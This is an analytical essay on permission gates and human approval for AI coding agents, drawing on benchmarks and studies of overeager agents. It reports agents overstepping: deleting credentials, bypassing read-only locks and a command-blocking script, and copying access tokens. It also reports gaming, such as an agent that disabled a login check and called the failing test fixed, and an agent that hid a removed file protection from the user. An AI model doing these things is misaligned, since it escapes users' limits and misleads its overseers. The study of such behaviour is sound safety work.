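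If an agent must be able to delete something, delayed deletion and separate backups are more dependable safeguards than anyone's judgment, because the data can still be recovered if everyone misjudged the deletion. The agent shouldn't hold any credential that can end the delay or erase the backups. Neither measure can recall customer data or an access key that the agent has sent elsewhere, so protecting those requires limiting what the agent can read and which services it can contact.

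## Whether agents recognize the boundary unaided

The proposals so far put the decision to block an action outside the agent, in a rule, a second model, a person or a limited credential. A simpler one is to tell the agent when to stop and ask. If agents did this reliably, a separate gate would matter much less.

In some ways the agent is better placed than a gate to decide. It has read the tool outputs that auto mode's classifier doesn't receive. It can also ask "which of these three branches do you mean?" before writing any command, and most users could answer that easily.

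### Instructions to stop and ask

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reproduces the prompt of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Part of the prompt tells the model to consider the reversibility and blast radius of its actions. The model may edit files and run tests freely, but it should check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as dropping a table, force-pushing or commenting on a pull request. The reason given is that losing work or deleting a branch can do much more harm than a pause.

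The prompt also limits approvals, so a user who approves one force-push has not approved force-pushing in every context. It tells the model to investigate an unfamiliar file or branch before deleting it, because it may be the user's unfinished work. An agent that followed these instructions would probably have asked before deleting PocketOS's storage volume.

But a prompt doesn't show how often a model obeys it, and the PocketOS agent probably had a written warning too. In Bui's design, the prompt is only the first of five safety layers. The others restrict the agent's tools, ask for approval, check each call inside the tool and let users write scripts that block calls. Bui also describes "instruction fade-out", in which early instructions lose their influence during a long session. OpenDev tries to counter this by inserting reminders when they become relevant.

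### UnderSpecBench

An instruction to ask about unclear requests helps only if the agent notices that a request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice, using a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. Some of the same researchers had already tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, but this time they ran the agents without a gate.

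UnderSpecBench has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. The requests vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one (two levels). This gives $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ requests per family and $69 \times 32 = 2{,}208$ in total.

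One family involves deleting a stale branch. Suppose a repository contains Alex's finished branch `alex/login-old`, another of Alex's branches with unfinished login work, and a colleague's old login branch. Alex wants only `alex/login-old` deleted. The requests below illustrate the benchmark's definitions and are not its actual prompts.

| What varies | Alex's request | What the agent has to work out |
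| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Nothing | "Delete `alex/login-old` from the test repository." | Nothing |
| Intent | "`alex/login-old` is still in the test repository." | Whether Alex wants it deleted |
| Target | "Delete the old login branch from the test repository." | Which of the three branches Alex means |
| Blast radius | "Delete `alex/login-old` from the shared production repository." | Whether the action needs extra care |
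| All three | "The old login branch is still in the shared production repository." | All of the above |

An agent that receives the last request should ask which branch Alex means and whether Alex wants anything deleted, because listing the branches won't reveal either.

Ji and colleagues ran all the requests with five combinations of agent software and model. A program compared the system before and after each run and counted an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed.

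| Agent software and model | Agent acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs with an action | Asked the user |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
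| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that counts only runs in which the agent acted. Both ranges depend on the benchmark's even mix of clear and vague requests, and real developers' requests are unlikely to be split evenly.

Accuracy depended most on how clearly the request identified the target. When the request identified it uniquely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct. With the vaguest references, 8.6% were correct and 75.1% affected a wrong object. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from the files around them instead of asking. Vague intent had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

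Even when the request named the target, about a third of actions overstepped. Some of the requests behind those actions left the intent vague, but others stated it fully.

The agents acted almost as often when there were signs of a large blast radius, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. DeepSeek-v4 acted equally often on both and has extra weight in these averages, but no combination's rate fell by more than five points. This may be because the researchers changed only the wording. An agent that looked around found the same files and services in both versions and may have discounted the word "production". However, auto mode's classifier was more cautious on high-impact systems in the earlier test, which is an argument for a separate gate.

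The agents also exceeded their authorized scope most often on the tasks where mistakes spread furthest. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% on other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls. For example, an agent may silence one alert by editing a setting that governs many alerts.

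Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger or newer ones may do better. The results are stronger evidence of which mistakes agents make, especially guessing at an unclear target, than of how often current agents make them.

### When agents stop

The agents in UnderSpecBench almost never refused outright. Some asked a question, while others stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because it is obvious what to ask when the target is missing. As the intent became less clear, the rate at which Claude Code with Haiku asked questions rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% for requests with the vaguest intent.

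The software around the model mattered too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, and they recommend that other products do the same.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and stop when the request is clear. Even when the target was uniquely identified, Codex acted in only 51.7% of runs and Claude Code in 65.3%. Many of those stops may have been justified, because some requests were vague about intent. But an instruction that makes an agent ask more often will probably add needless questions along with useful ones. OpenDev's argument that a pause does little harm is convincing for a single pause, but less so when an agent pauses many times a day.

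### Stating the limits in the request

A developer can also write down what an agent may touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each scenario combines a harmless request with traps, such as an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted that file when asked to tidy the folder.

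The researchers turned off confirmation prompts but kept the products' default system prompts, so any safety instructions from their makers still applied. In one run, a test was failing with an "unauthorized" error, and a user asked Claude Code to make it pass. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, replaced a login check that rejected everyone with one that let everyone through. It left a comment where the real check belonged and reported the problem as fixed.

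Before admitting a scenario, the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of doing the task. They compared the set of traps $T$ that each script triggered and required that

$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{overeager}}, \qquad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

In a task to clean up an unfamiliar folder, the cautious script deleted only temporary files and triggered no traps. The moderate one also deleted an old database script, which triggered one trap, and the overeager one deleted two whole folders and triggered two. The requirement ensures that each scenario can be used to distinguish careful agents from reckless ones. It also means that every scenario contains something the agent can break. Many ordinary sessions don't, so the resulting rates don't measure frequency in everyday use.

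The researchers wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a section headed "Scope of consent". They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

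Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given a stated scope checks its actions against that text instead of inferring the boundary. The files, task and traps were the same with and without the section stating the scope. An agent that could infer from the files what it shouldn't touch would have behaved well without that section, but GLM-4.6 triggered traps in 13 scenarios once it was removed.

There are other explanations. The section may tell the agent something it can't learn from the files, just as a list of what to leave alone would help a human contractor make fewer mistakes. It may also make the model more careful in general by suggesting that this user is strict. Removing the section also arguably changes what the user has authorized, while the benchmark's answer key stays the same. When people rechecked 50 runs, they disagreed with six of the benchmark's 25 findings of overeagerness.

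Stating a limit unrelated to the trap could separate these explanations. If agents then triggered the trap less often, the text would be making them more careful in general. If they didn't, the specific information would matter.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Rerunning the MiniMax test that omitted the scope section with a different random seed gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied several other features, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated scope, 12.2% with a hint in a README file and 11.8% with an explicit limit. Those differences could easily be chance. The researchers describe the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked set especially sensitive to the wording, so the larger set is a better guide to the average effect.

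The 11.8% figure matters more to a developer who hopes to rely on instructions, because it is the share of scenarios in which agents overstepped even though the request included a limit. In one run under an explicit limit, GLM-4.6, working in the open-source agent OpenHands, deleted a folder despite the instruction in its README not to delete it. The agents in SABER also seldom changed course after a warning in the workspace.

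### How much the rates depend on the test

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by largely the same researchers, searches for each agent's weak points. It tested four agents with five models each, using 500 runs per pairing. Agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

SNARE sorts its scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach they invite and by how the user gives or withholds permission. For each group, it estimates how often the agent oversteps, using a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution that starts with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Each run in which the agent oversteps adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each clean run adds 1 to $\beta$. In every round, SNARE sets aside at least 15 runs for each kind of overreach, then draws a random value from each group's distribution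 and picks scenarios from the groups with the highest draws. It also adds one or two small nudges to the request or the files.

The paper calls its results elicitation rates, which measure how often SNARE can bring out the behaviour, and says neutral sampling would give lower rates. SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind an extra file or removes a file, even if the user would have been happy with the change.

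The two benchmarks rank the agents' safety very differently. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had an overeager rate of 1.1% in the first benchmark and 42.8% in SNARE, while Claude Code's rates were 27.7% and 19.6%. If OpenHands tends to leave extra files behind, SNARE's file rule could explain part of the reversal, but that is a guess. Someone choosing a product from either ranking would be relying heavily on how the researchers defined and provoked overreach.

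Both benchmarks found that the software around the model made more difference than the model. In SNARE, the software accounted for 56.1% of the explained variation and the model for 20.8%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two. Lower overeager rates didn't mean fewer completed tasks in the first benchmark, where OpenHands had the lowest rates and completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code.

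The tests in SNARE and the earlier benchmark differ too much to show whether newer models are improving. In Claude Code, GLM-5's rate in SNARE was 8.0%, lower than GLM-4.6's 12.8% in the earlier benchmark. In OpenHands, GLM-5's rate was 57.2%, higher than GLM-4.6's 4.5%.

### An explicit rule in realistic sessions

Lim and Neo audited the newest models in these studies, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in continuations of real coding sessions. They chose this method partly because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When a judge model compared the continuations with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. The audited model's text hinted that it might suspect a test in only 5 of the 900 audits.

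The judge rated, from 1 to 10, both how far the agent's actions went beyond the user's request and how serious the consequences were. The reported averages combine the two into one score, so they don't distinguish a large overstep that did no harm from a small one that did serious harm. They ranged from 1.38 for Terra to 1.53 for Kimi K3. About seven in ten runs received the lowest possible score, so most runs were harmless even though the scenarios invited overreach.

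One scenario produced far more overreach than the others. The agent had to add a feature that required editing a file that turned out to be read-only. Each model tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In one session, Terra found a flag that protected the file from changes, removed it, made the edit and never mentioned this to the user.

A read-only error is ambiguous, because the file's permissions may be wrong and the user asked for the feature. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any session, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100. In one session, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it. In another, it unlocked the file, reread the rule and put the change in a different file.

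This is the best evidence that instructions can work. Two of the three models obeyed a specific rule in every session, although zero violations in 100 sessions would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3.6%. A model can apparently follow a written rule well without being good at noticing when to ask. DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in only 1.7% of its UnderSpecBench runs.

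The rule named the forbidden action exactly, whereas OpenDev's prompt leaves more for the model to interpret. None of the four studies compared the same agent with and without a general instruction like OpenDev's. The audits also used a minimal system prompt, so a product with fuller instructions might do better.

The companies that make these models have reported similar behaviour outside such tests. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot described Kimi K3 as excessively proactive. Anthropic reported that in rare cases Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions, for example by giving the `git` command another name to get past a script that blocked it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Like Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, these cases show that the problem occurs in practice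 but not how often.

Specific instructions are therefore worth writing, and naming the exact target is probably the easiest way to improve a request. But Kimi K3's 13 violations show that a written rule isn't enough to protect a file that must not change. A sandbox that keeps the file read-only, and that the agent has no authority to alter, would protect it whether or not the model follows the rule.

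## Whether people catch dangerous requests

Several of the gates described so far ask a person to approve or refuse an action if no rule covers it, but this improves safety only if the person refuses dangerous actions.

### What a person can add

A person may know things that a classifier never receives. The developer who said "clean up old branches" may know that a colleague still needs one, and the one who said "cancel my job" would probably recognize the job's name. A person can also refuse the goal itself. If an agent asks to delete last year's test database, a classifier can check that the user requested it, but an administrator may remember that an audit starts next week and cancel the whole cleanup.

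Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions. One developer described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. When an agent asks to delete something, this developer asks why and, if the reason is good, deletes it personally.

The same developer was less successful at refusing a goal. After the developer turned down several requests while debugging with Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A "no" at a prompt usually rejects one command, so Salerno and colleagues recommend also letting users rule out a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file could then also forbid any plan that needs the password.

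Finally, a person can be held responsible. PegasusAI Studio, a web platform where scientists use coding agents to run computations on shared clusters, relies on this. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe how every job an agent submits carries the user's identity, so the cluster's records attribute the job to that user, and the agent has no access that the user lacks. However, the user would be answerable for the job even if the agent had submitted it without asking for approval.

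The platform has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project folders but needs confirmation to write anywhere else in the home directory, where it might alter its own permission settings. It also needs confirmation to submit a computation to the cluster, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

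Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that an agent can carry it out reliably without human correction. Resubmitting a computation after a repair is one candidate for autopilot. After a failed run, the platform records whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether a later run succeeded, then prompts the user to say whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. When the paper appeared, the team had not yet collected any of this feedback for evaluation, and the platform's own developers were still its main users.

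Requiring the user's approval is a reasonable default when nobody knows how often the agent is wrong. But the paper doesn't measure how often users refuse a bad submission, so it doesn't show that approval works. In one case study, an agent repaired the software for reconstructing an image of a black hole, with the user's approval, and the next run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. Approval evidently didn't prevent a quick repair, but the case doesn't show whether the user would have noticed a harmful change.

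Anthropic's post announcing auto mode as the default still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But it also reports an experiment in which people reviewed actions very badly.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

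Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
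| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They refused six of the 116 in the column for commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no reason to know who owned a file and nothing to lose if it disappeared. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the environment was valuable. A developer has much more reason to pay attention to a command that would delete their own customers' records. But people who know they're being evaluated often take more care than usual.

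Anthropic also tested its own product and published the result while promoting it. It doesn't list the commands or say how often auto mode and the testers refused harmless requests in the same sessions. Those refusals matter because a gate that blocks everything would score 100%. Auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% in March suggests it wasn't blocking indiscriminately. But clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest to judge, and auto mode missed far more when Ji and colleagues gave it ambiguous requests.

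People did much better in Yan's experiment, which was independent of Anthropic. Participants who reviewed each action separately refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their assigned tasks. About 65% refused to let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 79% refused to let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Only 12% refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

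That experiment was a simulation too, so a lack of real consequences can't by itself explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Yan's participants didn't work in software, so technical expertise doesn't explain the difference either. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. They also made only 18 decisions, seven of which concerned overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. Any of these differences could have helped Yan's participants, but the two experiments can't show which mattered most.

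The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people who click through routine prompts miss obvious dangers. It is much weaker evidence of how an engineer would do when reviewing one planned change to a database they run, which is the situation Anthropic's advice concerns.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on Anthropic's 10-point harm scale and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that rated 7 or above, the level of production damage, and that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, and auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

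These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if harm was equally common in both modes. If ten sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, the rates would be about 6% and 2.5%. This could happen if an attempted action was enough to get a session flagged, because auto mode would block many of those attempts and add harmless sessions to its flagged total. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions it graded.

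The users were not comparable either, because auto mode was optional at the time and people who chose it may have had different habits or given the agent different work. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Even in manual mode, a person may not have seen the harmful action, since many users had written broad allow rules that let commands run without a prompt.

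The comparison counts harm in real projects, which the experiment could not do. Its result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it adds only modest support because there are so many possible sources of bias. A better test would randomly assign similar users to the two modes and count serious harm across all their sessions.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is not enough to establish that, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and wanted.

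The change during a session is better evidence. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, because those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

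Developers report the same decline. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Deadlines have a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described skipping review and only testing whether the result worked.

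Still, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, even allowing for the artificial setting. People may overestimate how careful they are, or they may look closely only when something in the prompt marks the request as unusual.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that safety peaks when the gate sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. Beyond that point, each extra request uses up attention needed for a more dangerous one. This result comes from a model applied to scored actions, not from a study of people.

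A small calculation with Anthropic's rates shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. One gate asks about all 100, and the person catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second. Another asks about only ten actions, three of them dangerous, and the person catches 17%. The expected number of dangerous actions stopped is

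$$2 \times 0.17 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.44 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times 0.17 = 0.51$$

The selective gate stops slightly more of the four dangerous actions, although it never requests approval for one of them, but both gates let more than three through. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue accounts for only a small part of what they missed, and fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

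Yan's results also suggest that asking people less often isn't enough, at least in a short session. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% among participants who decided all 18. The difference may be chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

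Fatigue also affects what software can learn from its users' past decisions, which some proposed systems use to predict future permissions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure instead of a real preference. Such a system could permanently allow actions that a tired developer approved without paying attention.

### Careful code reviewers who approve actions unread

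Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested whether developers who review an agent's code thoroughly also review its actions thoroughly. In an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, they asked how carefully respondents reviewed generated code and how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review.

Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance. The share who often approved an action without a close look was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet and outside services, at 36%.

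Of all the developers who responded, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. But at least a fifth often approved changes to deployment, database or production settings without close review, so a check-in won't necessarily stop a bad change.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among respondents aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. This doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. However, the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

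Being responsible for code didn't reliably stop people from approving it without fully understanding it either. Almost half of respondents (46%) worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

One habit did go with closer attention. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, less often approved four kinds of action without close review:

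- reading secrets and other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. General carefulness is probably not the whole explanation for why people inspect diffs, because respondents who said they generally reviewed code carefully were no more careful about any of the seven kinds of action.

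These findings are all self-reported. The sample isn't representative, since the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. They also discarded most of the original 583 submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast, among other reasons. Approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, since a developer who has approved the same test command 20 times has little reason to study it again.

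### Which requests to send to a person

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic. For example, an agent might plan to move customer records to a new table, update the code and then drop the old table. A developer reviewing the plan can object to the third step before the agent starts. If the same step appears an hour later as one command among dozens, the developer may not notice that it deletes the only copy.

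These rates fit the idea that people judge better when they make fewer, larger decisions with visible effects, but they don't prove it. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous. Plans may also need correction more often than commands do. And a plan can omit important details. Someone who approves "delete the stale branches" doesn't know which branches the agent will choose.

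The content of an approval prompt probably matters as much as how often it appears. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that diffs and plans give users the most information. The most common prompt in current products, a raw command on a single line, gives much less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, found that participants readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed. When the same checks passed despite a defect, participants often missed the defect and felt confident anyway. The study covered finished code, not permission prompts, but a dangerous command that looks routine presents a similar problem.

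Suppose an agent is about to delete three branches from a team's server. The approval prompt could show only the `git push` command with the three names. It could instead show that two of the branches belong to the user, and that the third has work a colleague added yesterday that exists nowhere else. The user can answer the second version from what they already know or by asking the colleague. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult.

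Nobody has shown that such prompts improve people's decisions. In CAPER's evaluation, a report of a command's effects helped a model distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones, but people may respond differently. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previews improve people's decisions or only make them more confident. Detailed prompts also take longer to read, so users would soon lose patience with a gate that showed one for every command.

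A person's attention is therefore best used on questions that they can answer and the gate can't, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch or whether an ambiguous request covered the production system. The second question suits people well because developers seem to notice misunderstandings readily. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

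If a user already knows the answer should be no, a deny rule is better than a prompt. Yan asked participants in advance about example agent actions. Some said "never" to an action but later set an "ask" rule for its category. When the agent then requested the same action, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

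## What blocking costs legitimate engineering work

Every permission gate sometimes stops work that the developer wanted done. Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to be dangerous, how much damage it could do, and how much a mistaken block would disrupt the work.

### When to block automatically

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is dangerous, $L$ the loss if a dangerous action runs, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of $pL$. Blocking it costs something only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is $(1-p)c$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

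$$pL > (1-p)c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L+c}$$

Suppose a false block costs a developer three minutes, or 5 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. If the action could destroy data worth 50,000 dollars, the gate should block it once the chance of that loss exceeds 0.01%. If the worst outcome is losing a build folder that costs 20 dollars to recreate, the threshold is 20%. OpenAI follows a rougher version of this rule. According to its *Running Codex safely*, low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless, and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

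Estimating $p$ is the hard part, because nobody can tell from a single command whether its chance of causing harm is one in 5,000 or one in 50,000. Records help only slowly. A team would need about 30,000 harmless runs of a command to be 95% confident that it causes harm less than once in 10,000 runs. For very large losses, the formula therefore works in practice much like a rule for a fixed category of actions. The gate blocks every deletion of production data unless there is strong evidence that the deletion is safe, such as a request that names the table and a recent backup.

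### When to ask a person

A prompt costs something every time, because the developer has to read it even if the action is harmless. If the developer catches a share $q$ of dangerous requests, asking prevents an expected loss of $pqL$. With $c$ now standing for the cost of the interruption, asking is better than allowing the action when

$$pqL > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{qL}$$

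The table keeps $c$ at 5 dollars. It uses two catch rates, 13.6% for Anthropic's testers and 59.6% for Yan's participants who approved actions one by one.

| Possible loss | Block automatically above | Ask above, if the person catches 13.6% | Ask above, if the person catches 59.6% |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 20 dollars | 20% | Never | 42% |
| 1,000 dollars | 0.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 dollars | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

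The threshold for the largest loss rises about sevenfold with the less attentive reviewer. For the smallest loss, the formula gives a threshold of 184%, so it is never worth interrupting that reviewer over a loss that small.

Asking is worthwhile only when a prompt costs less than a false block, as it usually does. If both cost $c$, blocking would cost at most $c$, while asking would cost $c$ plus any loss from what the person missed. Suppose a developer at the keyboard answers in ten seconds, which costs about 30 cents, while a false block still costs 5 dollars. With 50,000 dollars at stake and a 13.6% catch rate, asking is the best choice only when $p$ is between about 0.004% and 0.011%. Above that range, the gate should block the action. With a 59.6% catch rate, the range widens to between 0.001% and 0.023%.

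These figures depend on someone being there to answer the prompt. If the developer has gone home, the agent waits until morning, and the prompt may delay the work much longer than a block that lets the agent try something else.

### Why most blocks are false

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates of 17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks, the gate would catch about eight dangerous actions, miss two and stop 40 harmless ones. Although the gate stops few harmless actions, about five in six blocks would be false because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 999 to one.

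| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

In the middle row, the false blocks cost 200 dollars in total, at 5 dollars each. The gate saves money if the dangerous actions it stops would have cost more than about 24 dollars each on average. Even then, a developer who sees five false alarms for every real one may decide that the gate is broken.

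The same method can help decide how strict a gate should be. Auto mode's first stage alone would have caught about one more of the ten dangerous actions, but it would also have blocked about 810 more harmless ones. At $5 per harmless action blocked, the extra catch would cost about $4,000. That is too much for ordinary coding but worth paying for work on a database worth $50,000. The exact break-even point is unreliable because Anthropic measured both miss rates on only 52 actions. Still, one level of strictness is unlikely to suit both kinds of work.

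A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how good a gate is. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which covers gates that check an agent's finished work, calls for reporting both error rates.

### What happens after a denial

A false block may cost much less than 5 dollars if the agent recovers by itself. In auto mode, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. For example, if the classifier wrongly blocks a command that deletes old log files by name pattern, the agent might list the files and delete only the ones it created. Anthropic says a false positive leads to a single retry. If a retry costs 5 cents, the threshold for blocking falls to one in a million for the 50,000-dollar loss and 0.25% for the 20-dollar one.

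Codex works in a similar way. OpenAI says that after a denial, the agent has to find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

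After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops leaving the agent to recover on its own and asks the user. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would reach twenty false denials after about 5,000 tool calls on average, so false blocks alone could trigger this fallback in a very long run. Three in a row may happen much sooner, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one command will probably block a slightly different version of it too. In the design Anthropic described in March, an unattended run from a script ended at that point because there was nobody to ask, so a few false blocks could mean losing a night's work.

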